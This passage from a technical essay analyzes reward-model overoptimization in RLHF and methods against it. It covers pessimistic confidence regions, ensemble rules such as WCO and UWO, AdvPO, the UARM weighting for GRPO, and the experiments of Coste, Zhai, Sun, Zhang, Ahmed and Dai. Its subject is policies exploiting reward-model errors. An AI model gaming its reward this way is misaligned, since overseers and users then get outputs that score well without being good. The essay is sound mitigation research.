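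Human comparisons don't measure the reward directly, so they need a further step. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a reward θᵀφ(x, y), with known, fixed features φ and bounded lengths for both θ and φ. They fit θ by maximum likelihood, build a confidence region around the estimate, and choose the policy with the highest average reward under the least favorable θ in the region. They construct a problem with four actions in which plain maximization loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

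For language models, it matters that Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector v from every feature vector before computing uncertainty. They do this because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but none about the first, which they share. Without v, the uncertainty of either response can be arbitrarily large, even though the shared feature has no effect on which one is better. Setting v to (1, 0) fixes this by canceling the shared feature. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

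The margin also grows quickly with the size of the rewards. It is proportional to 2 + e^c + e^−c, where c caps the size of any reward. Raising c from 1 to 5 makes the margin about 30 times wider, and narrowing it to its earlier width takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. This happens because almost everyone picks a response that is far better, so the comparison gives little information about how much better it is.

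The assumption of fixed features is less realistic. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of InstructGPT's reward model can be trained along with its final layer, and that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network. Theorists still use the assumption. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds a worst-case objective from the same kind of linear reward and confidence region.

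### How much the KL penalty already does

The KL penalty also limits how much plain training can exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z then raises a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β), since Z is at least 1. The average error on its responses is therefore at most exp(1/β) times the average error on the reference policy's responses. Plain training is thus also safe if the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses and β is large enough.

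*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees of this sort without pessimism, but they include a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The paper describes whether this factor is necessary as an open question, and notes that pessimistic designs are often hard to implement.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the pessimistic version, a policy proportional to π_ref · exp((r − b)/β), where r is an average of observed rewards and b shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. Its upper bound on the loss replaces exp(1/β) with the largest ratio, over all responses, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's. This ratio can be as large as exp(1/β), but it is much smaller if the reference policy already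 gives good responses fairly often. The loss shrinks like 1/n with strong regularization and like 1/√n with weak regularization, and no method can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

Their limit also grows with the number of possible responses, so its numerical value is useless for text. It is still useful for comparing how much data the two methods need. Pessimism needs data near the optimal policy, while the known guarantees for plain training require data on everything the policy can reach under the KL penalty.

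Buckman and colleagues show that penalizing distance from the policy that produced the data (measured by total variation rather than KL) is itself a form of pessimism. Its uncertainty estimate is trivial, treating every departure from that policy as equally uncertain. Unlike a penalty based on real uncertainty, this one doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy.

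### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Language model trainers rarely have a confidence region with a proof behind it. They more often have k reward models with scores R₁, …, R_k for a response. Coste and colleagues turn these scores into one reward with WCO, UWO or a plain mean:

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | μ = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k |
| Worst-case optimization (WCO) | the smallest of R₁, …, R_k |
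| Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) | μ − λσ², where σ² is the average of (R_i − μ)² |

The mean is not pessimistic, because one member with a very high score can pull it up. WCO has nothing to tune, and its minimum is a valid lower bound wherever at least one member does not overestimate the reward. The proof above requires only a valid lower bound to protect π̂, and the loss is then at most the average gap, on the comparison policy's responses, between the true reward and the minimum.

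The condition that at least one member does not overestimate the reward is demanding because it has to hold for every response. If five members erred independently, each as often upward as downward, all five would overestimate about 3% of responses, and training pushes the policy toward exactly these. Members trained on the same comparisons also share errors, so the real share may be higher. Coste and colleagues also acknowledge that such a conservative rule can lower performance.

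UWO can be less sensitive to a single odd score, but λ is hard to interpret. Variance is in squared units of reward, so doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty. A trainer who changes reward models or rescales their output has to choose λ again.

### An adversary who pays to lower the reward

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They start from a distribution p over the reward of a response; for an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. The adversary from the previous section may replace p with any distribution Q but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from p. The effective reward is what is left after the adversary's best choice:

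r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The same rewriting that gave the optimal policy in the opening section solves this. Let Q_opt be proportional to p · exp(−r/β). The expression in braces then equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q_opt) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Only the divergence depends on Q, and it is zero at Q = Q_opt, so

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This quantity is known in finance as the entropic risk measure. As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary closer to the original, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum, as in WCO.

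If p is normal, the adversary lowers its mean by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The penalty on the adversary adds back half of that reduction, leaving μ − σ²/(2β). This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when an ensemble's scores fall into two clusters. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

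| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | −24.40 |

At β = 1 the approximation is not pessimistic enough, because variance does not reflect that the disagreement is on the low side. At β = 0.2 it gives −5.2, far below every member's score. Suppose all ten members score a second response −3. Its variance is zero, so its reward stays at −3, and the variance rule ranks it above the first response even though every member scores the first response higher.

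Hahami and colleagues suggest higher-order corrections for lopsided distributions when the ensemble is large enough to estimate them. In this example, the first correction moves the value at β = 1 from −0.08 to −1.10, further from the exact value of −0.46.

They nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. Five or ten scores are only a sample of the possible rewards, and the exact formula applied to that sample can never go below the lowest score, even if the true reward plausibly could. The formula is also sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But the variance estimate is noisy too. For normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 20% takes 51. At β = 0.2, a true variance of 1 calls for a penalty of 2.5, and an estimate from five members would typically be off by about 1.8 in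 either direction. Training will then favor responses whose variance is underestimated.

### Choices hidden in the formula

The adversary's penalty coefficient and the policy's KL coefficient β can differ, but Hahami and colleagues say they set them equal for simplicity. This is somewhat reasonable, because a policy with a small β exploits errors more strongly and so needs a larger uncertainty penalty. But the resulting penalty weight λ can be extreme. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their PPO runs, which would imply λ = 50, while the value they found best for best-of-n sampling was 0.5.

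Subtracting uncertainty is a choice, because a Bayesian derivation can lead to adding it instead. Hahami and colleagues also give one that treats exp(r/β) as a likelihood and averages it over the uncertain reward. The result is β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. For normal distributions it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so the bonus for uncertainty is the same size as the earlier penalty. At β = 1, the split ensemble gets 1.78 instead of −0.46. A trainer who cares only about expected reward can use the mean, as noted earlier.

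The entropic reward is also not automatically the lower bound that the three-line guarantee requires. Its variance penalty subtracts σ/(2β) standard deviations. At β = 1, that is a quarter of a standard deviation for the essay in the earlier example and one standard deviation for the dialogue. The dialogue's reward drops from 2 to 0, which is still above its true reward of −1 in the misjudged world.

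The formula does give a weaker guarantee. By construction, the average reward under any distribution Q is at least r̃ − β · KL(Q ‖ p). So if the true distribution diverges from the believed distribution p by at most κ nats, the average true reward is at most βκ below the effective reward r̃.

### Penalizing the policy's average

The rules so far penalize each response separately, as if all of them were overrated at once. This is often more cautious than any single error could justify. Suppose a reward model is uncertain whether people like formal language. The rewards for a very formal response and a very casual one are then both uncertain, but an error about formality can't make both too high. If people dislike formality, the formal response is overrated and the casual one is underrated by the same amount.

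Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this in a method called AdvPO. They write the reward as wᵀe(x, y), where e is the reward model's last-layer embedding of the prompt and response and w is the weight vector of its final layer. The adversary picks one w for all responses, from a region of radius ρ around the estimate ŵ:

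max over π, min over w of { E_π[wᵀe] − E_ref[wᵀe] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The middle term averages over a set of acceptable reference responses, such as answers that people preferred. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The adversary's best choice has a closed form, and it leaves

ŵᵀg − ρ · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where M adds up the outer products of the embeddings in the preference data, plus a small regularizing term. The square root measures the length of g in units of uncertainty. Penalizing each response would instead average such lengths over all the responses, and the length of an average is never greater than the average of the lengths. The per-response penalty is therefore always at least as large.

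For example, suppose there are no reference responses, ρ = 1, and each embedding has a well-known feature with variance 0.01 and a formality feature with variance 1. The formal response is (1, 1) and the casual one is (1, −1), so each has an uncertainty of about 1.005. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average embedding of (1, 0), with an uncertainty of only 0.1. Per-response penalties subtract 1.005 from this policy's reward, about ten times as much as AdvPO does.

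During training, AdvPO subtracts a penalty proportional to eᵀM⁻¹g from each response's reward. This lowers the reward if the response pushes the policy's average further in a poorly known direction, and raises it if the response pulls the average back. The penalty for the same response therefore changes as the policy changes.

Zhu and colleagues' earlier pessimistic objective closely resembles this approach. It also penalizes the uncertainty of an average feature vector, with their v in place of the reference responses. The three-line proof still works when J₋ subtracts a single penalty for the whole policy. For the same confidence region, the resulting limit is at least as tight as the one from per-response penalties.

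Zhang and colleagues' lemma proves only that AdvPO is less conservative. They conclude from this that it improves the policy more effectively, but whether less caution is better depends on how large the errors are, so they test the conclusion with experiments. If errors on different prompts cancel, the average is safe even when individual answers are not. Averaging therefore suits a trainer who cares about mean quality, but it is poorly suited to preventing harms where one bad answer matters.

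### Where the margins have to hold

The guarantee requires the data to cover the comparison policy well, so that its average margin is small. It also requires the margins to be valid on every response that pessimistic training might choose, including responses unlike any in the data.

If the margins hold on the comparison policy's responses but are too small elsewhere, the limit on the loss gains a term equal to the average amount by which r − b exceeds the true reward on the responses that π̂ chooses. Plain maximization favors responses with overestimated rewards, and maximizing r − b still favors them when their uncertainty is also underestimated.

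Error margins that hold for every possible response at once must be very wide. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. If their errors were independent and normal, covering all of them with 95% probability would require margins of about 46 standard errors, and hardly any difference in reward would remain after subtracting that much.

A linear reward replaces all these separate errors with d unknown weights, and the margin then grows roughly with √d. For the Llama 7B model that Zhang and colleagues used, d is 4,096, so √d is 64, which is no improvement. The margin needed in practice is probably smaller, since embeddings of sensible text occupy far fewer than 4,096 directions. But nobody knows how many directions a policy can reach once it is optimizing against the reward model.

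In practice, trainers choose the margin's size by trial. Zhang and colleagues treat the squared radius as a hyperparameter and try 1, 5, 10 and 15, so the radius ρ is at most 3.9. They keep the value that stops uncertainty from climbing late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. They say that a region large enough to contain the truth with high probability can make training too pessimistic. Tuning the radius is reasonable, but the region then no longer has a stated probability of containing the truth, which the guarantee depends on.

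Their error bound also assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant to the uncertainty term. The constant is the same for all responses, so it does not affect which ones the penalty favors, but it increases the possible loss in the guarantee by twice its value.

The way the matrix M is built may cause a subtler problem. Zhu and colleagues build it from differences between the two responses in each comparison, while Zhang and colleagues add up the embeddings of individual responses. If a dataset always pairs long answers with long ones and short answers with short ones, it contains many examples of both lengths but no evidence about which length people prefer. A matrix of differences then contains no information about length, so the uncertainty about length stays high. With a matrix of individual embeddings that uncertainty would be low, and a policy that drifts toward longer answers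 could look well supported by the data.

A linear margin also cannot reflect differences that its features leave out. If the embedding does not distinguish a correct citation from an invented one, both get the same reward and the same small margin, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains.

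## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward: the experiments

The case for subtracting uncertainty from the reward rests on experiments, because nobody has proved that an ensemble's spread covers a reward model's errors on the text the trained policy produces. Coste and colleagues ran the first experiments using ensembles to counter overoptimization in RLHF.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

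Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. It wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model and labeled the better response in each pair. In a second version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to approximate the rate at which human labelers disagree.

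They then trained five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. All five saw the same flipped labels, so combining them can remove only the part of the error that depends on the seed. That part was noticeable under best-of-n, where the model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization when used alone, while others with lower losses did. A trainer could not have identified the safe model from validation loss.

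For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Generating and scoring the responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. WCO, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, showed no overoptimization, and neither did UWO, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean (here λ = 0.5). The plain mean also showed none without label noise, but with noise its gold reward eventually fell.

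At the largest n, the ensembles beat the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it (70% in the abstract). The exact percentages mean little, because the zero point of the gold score is arbitrary. They also compare scores only at the largest n, so with noisy labels, part of the gain is what the single models lost after their own peak.

### PPO with a small KL penalty

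PPO was a harder test. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO finished with a higher gold reward than single reward models and reduced its decline, but did not prevent it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, and its final gold reward was then considerably lower.

A twentyfold difference in the KL coefficient β can change how far the policy moves by much more than twentyfold. Suppose, to invent an example, that the proxy reward is 0.2 times the square root of the KL divergence. One more nat then adds about 0.1/√KL of reward, which equals the penalty of β per nat when KL = (0.1/β)². The policy stops at 0.25 nats with β = 0.2 and at 100 nats with β = 0.01. If subtracting uncertainty makes the smaller coefficient safe, the policy has far more room to improve.

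The small penalty does not explain the result by itself. If all five models overrate a response by 0.5, their variance is zero and nothing is subtracted. That error multiplies the response's odds in the optimal policy by exp(0.5/0.01), or about 5 × 10²¹, so a coefficient of 0.01 gives almost no protection at the optimum against errors the models share. I think subtraction removed many of the errors PPO would otherwise have found, the small penalty discouraged slow drift, and training ended before the policy found many of the remaining errors.

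Coste and colleagues extended one experiment to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a coefficient of 0.01, and the gold reward of the ensemble methods stayed close to its peak. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That seems too strong a conclusion from one size of reward model and one policy, but the result shows that the protection can last well beyond their usual run length.

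Several checks support the main finding. WCO and UWO matched or beat the average single model at every KL coefficient tried, and their lead was largest when the coefficient was small. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The gains persisted with 35% label noise, with smaller datasets, and with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy. PPO progressed more slowly with these larger reward models, so the researchers added a 6,000-step run, and the gap between ensembles and single models became clearer. Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

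With 25% label noise, the variance of the ensemble's scores rose about 2.5-fold during PPO on the ensemble mean, but only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Without noise, it started much lower and nearly tripled under the mean. This confirms that PPO moves toward responses on which the reward models disagree, and that the penalty prevents most of that movement. The variance is weaker evidence about quality, since UWO trains the policy to keep it low.

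The sample answers contain problems that no reward model in the experiment caught. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one but then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. The UWO policy wrote a shorter and more varied answer but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, and the WCO policy put it 43 miles away.

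### Averaging or subtraction?

An ensemble can help without any pessimism, because averaging five scores cancels some of their errors. To measure what subtraction adds, we need to compare it with the plain mean of the same ensemble. Coste and colleagues report win rates that allow this comparison. Each win rate compares the gold scores of a final policy with those of policies trained or selected with single reward models, so 50% means no improvement. All rows below use 25% label noise.

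| Method and reward model size | Mean | UWO | Added by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% | 3.6 points |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% | 0.4 points |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% | 1.5 points |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% | 8.2 points |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.9 points |

Under best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain, and for nearly all of it with the 44-million-parameter models. With PPO, subtracting uncertainty contributes at least as much as averaging. The PPO figures are noisy, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points across reward models and seeds, but the pattern is plausible. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the reference policy already gives, where much of the error is probably random variation between ensemble members, which averaging reduces. PPO can keep moving toward responses on which one or two members are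 badly wrong, and the mean still includes a fifth of each member's error.

A second trial supports this for PPO-style training. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their ensemble from low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights added to one frozen model. A LoRA ensemble needs little compute and memory, but its members tend to be too similar, so they added a training term that pushes the adapters' weight matrices apart. They subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of five members' scores from the reward.

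In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, training on the ensemble's mean led to clear overoptimization. With the uncertainty subtracted, the average over four seeds showed no overoptimization, and the gold reward ended higher even though the reward model's score was lower. The experiment directly compares the mean with the penalized mean over whole curves, and I find it the most convincing evidence after that of Coste and colleagues.

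Their comparison with ordinary RLHF is less informative, because the baseline used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. In the question-answering task, where both the policy and the reward model were Llama2-7B, the diverse ensemble was also more accurate on held-out preferences (72.0% against 68.5%), so some of the gain may come from a better reward estimate. The gold model for this task had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the proxy, although it was trained on more data.

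The opposite result appears in Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, and a smaller version of GPT-4o judged its answers against those of GPT-4o itself. For each method they report the highest win rate during training and the step at which it occurred:

| Reward | Step of the peak | Highest win rate |
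|---|---|---|
| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| UWO | 896 | 47.8% |
| WCO | 896 | 50.3% |
| Their probabilistic model (PURM) | 960 | 54.7% |

UWO and WCO peaked at the same step as the mean, so averaging alone explains the delayed peak here. At its peak, the UWO policy was less than a point better than the mean policy and slightly worse than the single-model policy. Coste and colleagues' percentages are final values, so both results can be right, since an ensemble may protect a policy from a late collapse without improving its best checkpoint. The UWO weight was also fixed at 0.5, the value from the earlier paper, although the rewards came from different models and probably had a different scale.

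PURM predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response and subtracts a penalty from the mean. With the penalty's weight at zero, it performed about as well as the ordinary single model. It reached 54.7% with a weight of 10, and with a weight of 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. This suggests that the gain comes from the subtraction rather than from a better estimate of the mean. All the reported peaks fall on multiples of 64 steps, so PURM's peak may be only one evaluation later than the ensembles'.

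PURM's penalty also depends on more than uncertainty. Sun and colleagues measure how much a response's predicted reward distribution overlaps with those of other recently sampled responses. Suppose the others all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while a response with mean 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of exp(−2), about 0.14. With a penalty weight of 10, the penalties are 10 and 1.4. The high-scoring response gains 8.6 points on top of its 4-point lead, although the two predictions are equally uncertain. Subtracting the standard deviation directly, which is closer to the rules in the theory, gave worse results in their experiments. So PURM's gain may come partly from amplifying scores that stand out.

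Zhang and colleagues compute uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model, so the question of averaging doesn't arise. One of their baselines subtracts this uncertainty from the reward of each response separately. Compared with plain PPO using the same kind of reward model, it won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 27% on 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. On 100 summarization prompts, it won 50% and lost 30%. If there were no difference between the methods, gaps at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time on dialogue and about 3% of the time on summarization. This is modest evidence that subtraction can help without an ensemble.

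Their method, AdvPO, instead penalizes the uncertainty of the policy's average. It beat the per-response penalty by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue and by 67% to 30% on summarization, which is consistent with their argument that per-response penalties are too cautious. But AdvPO also uses reference responses, and the version without them lost to the full version by 17% to 74% on summarization, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from penalizing the average.

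### Cheaper ensembles and less favorable trials

Running several reward models during training takes extra compute and memory, which has led to lighter versions. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one shared network with three final layers, or heads, that each produced a score. The lowest score served as the reward, as in WCO. The policy and the reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. The experiments ran PPO for 15 epochs and averaged the results over three seeds. With plain PPO, gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. The three-headed model largely avoided the fall and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models.

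This is somewhat surprising, because heads that share the same features cannot disagree about anything those features leave out. Perhaps the errors PPO exploited in this setup came mostly from the final layer. Or perhaps three separately trained models started from the same fine-tuned network are not very diverse either, which would make the full ensemble easy to match. Ahmed and colleagues didn't train a PPO policy on the mean of the heads, so we can't separate the effect of averaging from that of pessimism. They used three members because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between three and four.

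Ensembles look worse in experiments run to test a rival method. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Their baselines included WCO and UWO with four reward models, and most of the baselines overoptimized. Responses grew to nearly the maximum length under both UWO and plain PPO, but were shorter under WCO. The four reward models all seem to have scored longer responses higher, which left UWO's variance penalty little to subtract.

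Dai and colleagues describe their ensemble baselines as changes to the reward and don't mention a KL penalty for them. If they used none, their result roughly matches what Coste and colleagues found for PPO without a KL penalty. We can then infer little from it about combining an ensemble with a KL penalty, which worked best for Coste and colleagues.

Their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), treats uncertainty as either present or absent. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in the preference data. If the policy picks a token with a predicted probability below one in ten thousand, training assigns the continuation a very low value. Other tokens keep their ordinary value. The researchers object that ensemble penalties also lower the reward of responses the data cover well, which can steer the policy away from the best of them. BSPO had the highest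 gold reward for all three proxy sizes.

They also ran a test without a gold model. The reward model, now with 7 billion parameters, learned from an existing preference dataset, and GPT-4o compared checkpoints from the middle and the end of training. These are the win rates against the starting policy:

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
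| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

WCO kept the policy from becoming worse than it was at the start but barely improved it, as one would expect from a rule that is safe and too cautious. There were only two checkpoints, though, so performance might have peaked between them or before the first.

### How strong was the KL baseline?

Every trainer already has a KL penalty available, so subtracting uncertainty from the reward is worth the extra effort only if it works better than a KL penalty with a well-chosen coefficient. Few of the trials include this comparison.

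| Trial | Largest policy | What it reports | KL settings for the baseline | Plain mean tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste et al. | 1.4B | Whole gold curves | Several, best one chosen | Yes |
| Zhai et al. | 7B | Whole gold curves | One shown | Yes, on summarization |
| Zhang et al. | 7B | Gold curves and final win rates | 0 for the curves, 0.05 for the win rates | Single reward model |
| Sun et al. | 3B | Win-rate curves | One shown | Yes |
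| Ahmed et al. | 1.3B | Whole gold curves | One shown | No |
| Dai et al. | 7B | Gold curves, two judged checkpoints | Several, compared with BSPO | No |

Coste and colleagues picked the penalty coefficient that gave each method the best final gold reward. A real trainer couldn't do that, but it treats all the methods alike. They chose 0.01 almost everywhere and 0.1 for the ensemble mean under label noise. This also supports subtraction, since the mean needed a stronger penalty than WCO or UWO to do its best. They estimated KL divergence from half the squared log-ratio, which is accurate only while the policy stays close to the reference, so the distances on their horizontal axis are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

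Zhai and colleagues plot gold reward against KL divergence and find that on summarization their method reaches a higher gold reward with less KL. This rules out the simplest worry, that the penalized policy only looked better because it had moved less in the same number of steps, but it doesn't show how the baseline would have done with a different KL coefficient. Their KL penalty itself is sound. They put the squared log-ratio in the loss, and differentiating it on the policy's own samples gives 2 · log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π, which has the right direction on average. As described earlier, the plain log-ratio in the same place gives a gradient that averages to zero.

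For their gold curves, Zhang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimization, and they mislabeled 30% of the training pairs. Over 1,500 steps, PPO's gold reward rose and then declined, while AdvPO stayed at a small KL divergence with a high gold reward. But a baseline with no KL penalty is the easiest one to beat, and a KL penalty would also have kept the divergence small, so the curves don't show whether PPO with a tuned coefficient would have done as well.

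Their win rates use a coefficient of 0.05 for every method, with reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order reversed, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted. AdvPO beat PPO by 31% to 20% on dialogue and by 75% to 18% on summarization. The judging looks careful to me, but the checkpoint selection is a bigger concern. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which is risky if the policy is exploiting the reward model. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. This gave AdvPO a form of uncertainty-based early stopping that PPO lacked, so the win rates combine the effects of AdvPO's training method and early stopping.

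Subtracting from the reward can also slow training for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues noticed that it acted much like a lower learning rate, so they rescaled the penalized reward to its original size. Without such a correction, curves plotted against training steps can be misleading, including those of Sun and colleagues.

Implementation seems to matter a lot as well. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the LoRA-ensemble penalty in two versions and reported the better one for each dataset. On dialogue, AdvPO beat it by 65.5% to 19%, a far wider margin than over plain PPO. This suggests that the LoRA ensemble did worse than no penalty at all, though such indirect comparisons can mislead. By the same comparison, an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did about as well as plain PPO. Its members were less than half the size of the 7-billion-parameter model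 that PPO used, so any benefit from the penalty had to make up for weaker reward models, as it realistically would with a fixed memory budget.

### Larger models and GRPO

None of these trials used a policy above 7 billion parameters, and none used GRPO. Hahami and colleagues still start from the mean, WCO and UWO in 2026, although the evidence for these rules has grown little. Pan and colleagues use GRPO, but they reweight responses instead of subtracting from their rewards. They think ensembles take too much compute when a trainer has to score large models throughout training.

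Results from PPO may not carry over directly, because GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation after any penalty. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 4, and only the last score is uncertain. Their advantages change with the penalty as follows:

| Penalty on the last response | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
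| 6 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.63 |

A penalty of 3 brings the last response level with the second and third, as intended. It also discourages the first response 73% more strongly, although that response's score and uncertainty haven't changed. A penalty of 6 turns strong encouragement of the last response into almost equally strong discouragement. The right λ therefore depends on how widely the scores in each group are spread, so a value tuned for PPO is unlikely to suit every group.

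If all four scores are equally uncertain, subtracting the uncertainty doesn't change the advantages. The policy then takes as large a step on a prompt where the reward model's uncertainty is high as on one where it is low.

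## Giving uncertain responses less weight in the gradient

When every response to a prompt is equally uncertain, multiplying the advantages by a weight can shorten GRPO's step on that prompt, but subtracting a penalty from the rewards cannot.

### Shrinking a noisy score

The reliability weight comes from the statistics of noisy measurements. Suppose the proxy reward r is the true reward (the signal) plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues use this model for one form of overoptimization, which they call regressional Goodhart. If true rewards average m and the noise averages zero, the expected true reward of a response with score r is

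m + (r − m) · Var(signal) / (Var(signal) + Var(noise))

Each response's score is multiplied by this fraction, which is its weight. If the noise is equally large for all responses, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Unequal noise can change the ranking, as it did for the essay and the dialogue in the earlier example.

Gao and colleagues' full formula also subtracts the average noise, which a weight cannot do. If a reward model overrates every bulleted list by almost exactly 2 points, the noise variance is small, so the weight is close to 1 and the policy learns to write bulleted lists.

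### From an interval to a weight

Pan and colleagues turn this formula into a training method for GRPO, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM). Their reward model is trained on numerical ratings rather than comparisons. It predicts a series of quantiles for each response, and the predicted median serves as the proxy reward. For the 90th percentile, for example, the training loss penalizes a prediction below the actual rating nine times as much as one equally far above it, which pushes the prediction up until about 90% of ratings fall below it.

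A calibration step then turns the quantiles into an interval. For each response in a held-out rated set, the method counts how many neighboring gaps between quantiles the shortest interval must span to contain the actual rating. It then applies a count large enough for 90% of the set to every new response. The interval is wide where the predicted quantiles are far apart. It contains the true rating 90% of the time on average if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Policy training changes that distribution, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

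During policy training, the width of the interval becomes a noise variance:

σᵢ² = (width / 1.645)²

For normally distributed noise, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing that width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. UARM therefore treats its scores as less reliable than its intervals imply.

The signal variance τ² is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise variance. If the result is negative, the method replaces it with zero, and it always adds a small constant. The new advantage is

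[τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)] · (rᵢ − μ) / τ

where μ is the ordinary, unweighted mean of the group's scores.

Pan and colleagues describe the result as standard GRPO when the noise is the same for every response. The advantages keep the same proportions but are multiplied by √(τ²/(τ² + σ²)), which gives the shorter step that subtraction could not produce. If noise accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the advantages shrink to 71% of their usual size, and if it accounts for 90%, to 32%.

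### A good response below a distorted mean

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8. A long answer full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20 because the reward model misjudges it. The four scores average 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one an advantage of 1.66. Scores of 5.5 and 2.5 for the other two answers fit these figures.

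According to Pan and colleagues, UARM gives the misjudged answer a wide interval and brings its advantage close to zero. But the mean stays at 9, so the good answer keeps a negative advantage at any positive weight. To see how large it is, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 for the three ordinary answers and set the small constant to 0.0001. The advantages then depend on the noise in the misjudged answer:

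| Noise in the misjudged answer (standard deviation) | Good answer (8) | Answer scoring 5.5 | Answer scoring 2.5 | Misjudged answer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
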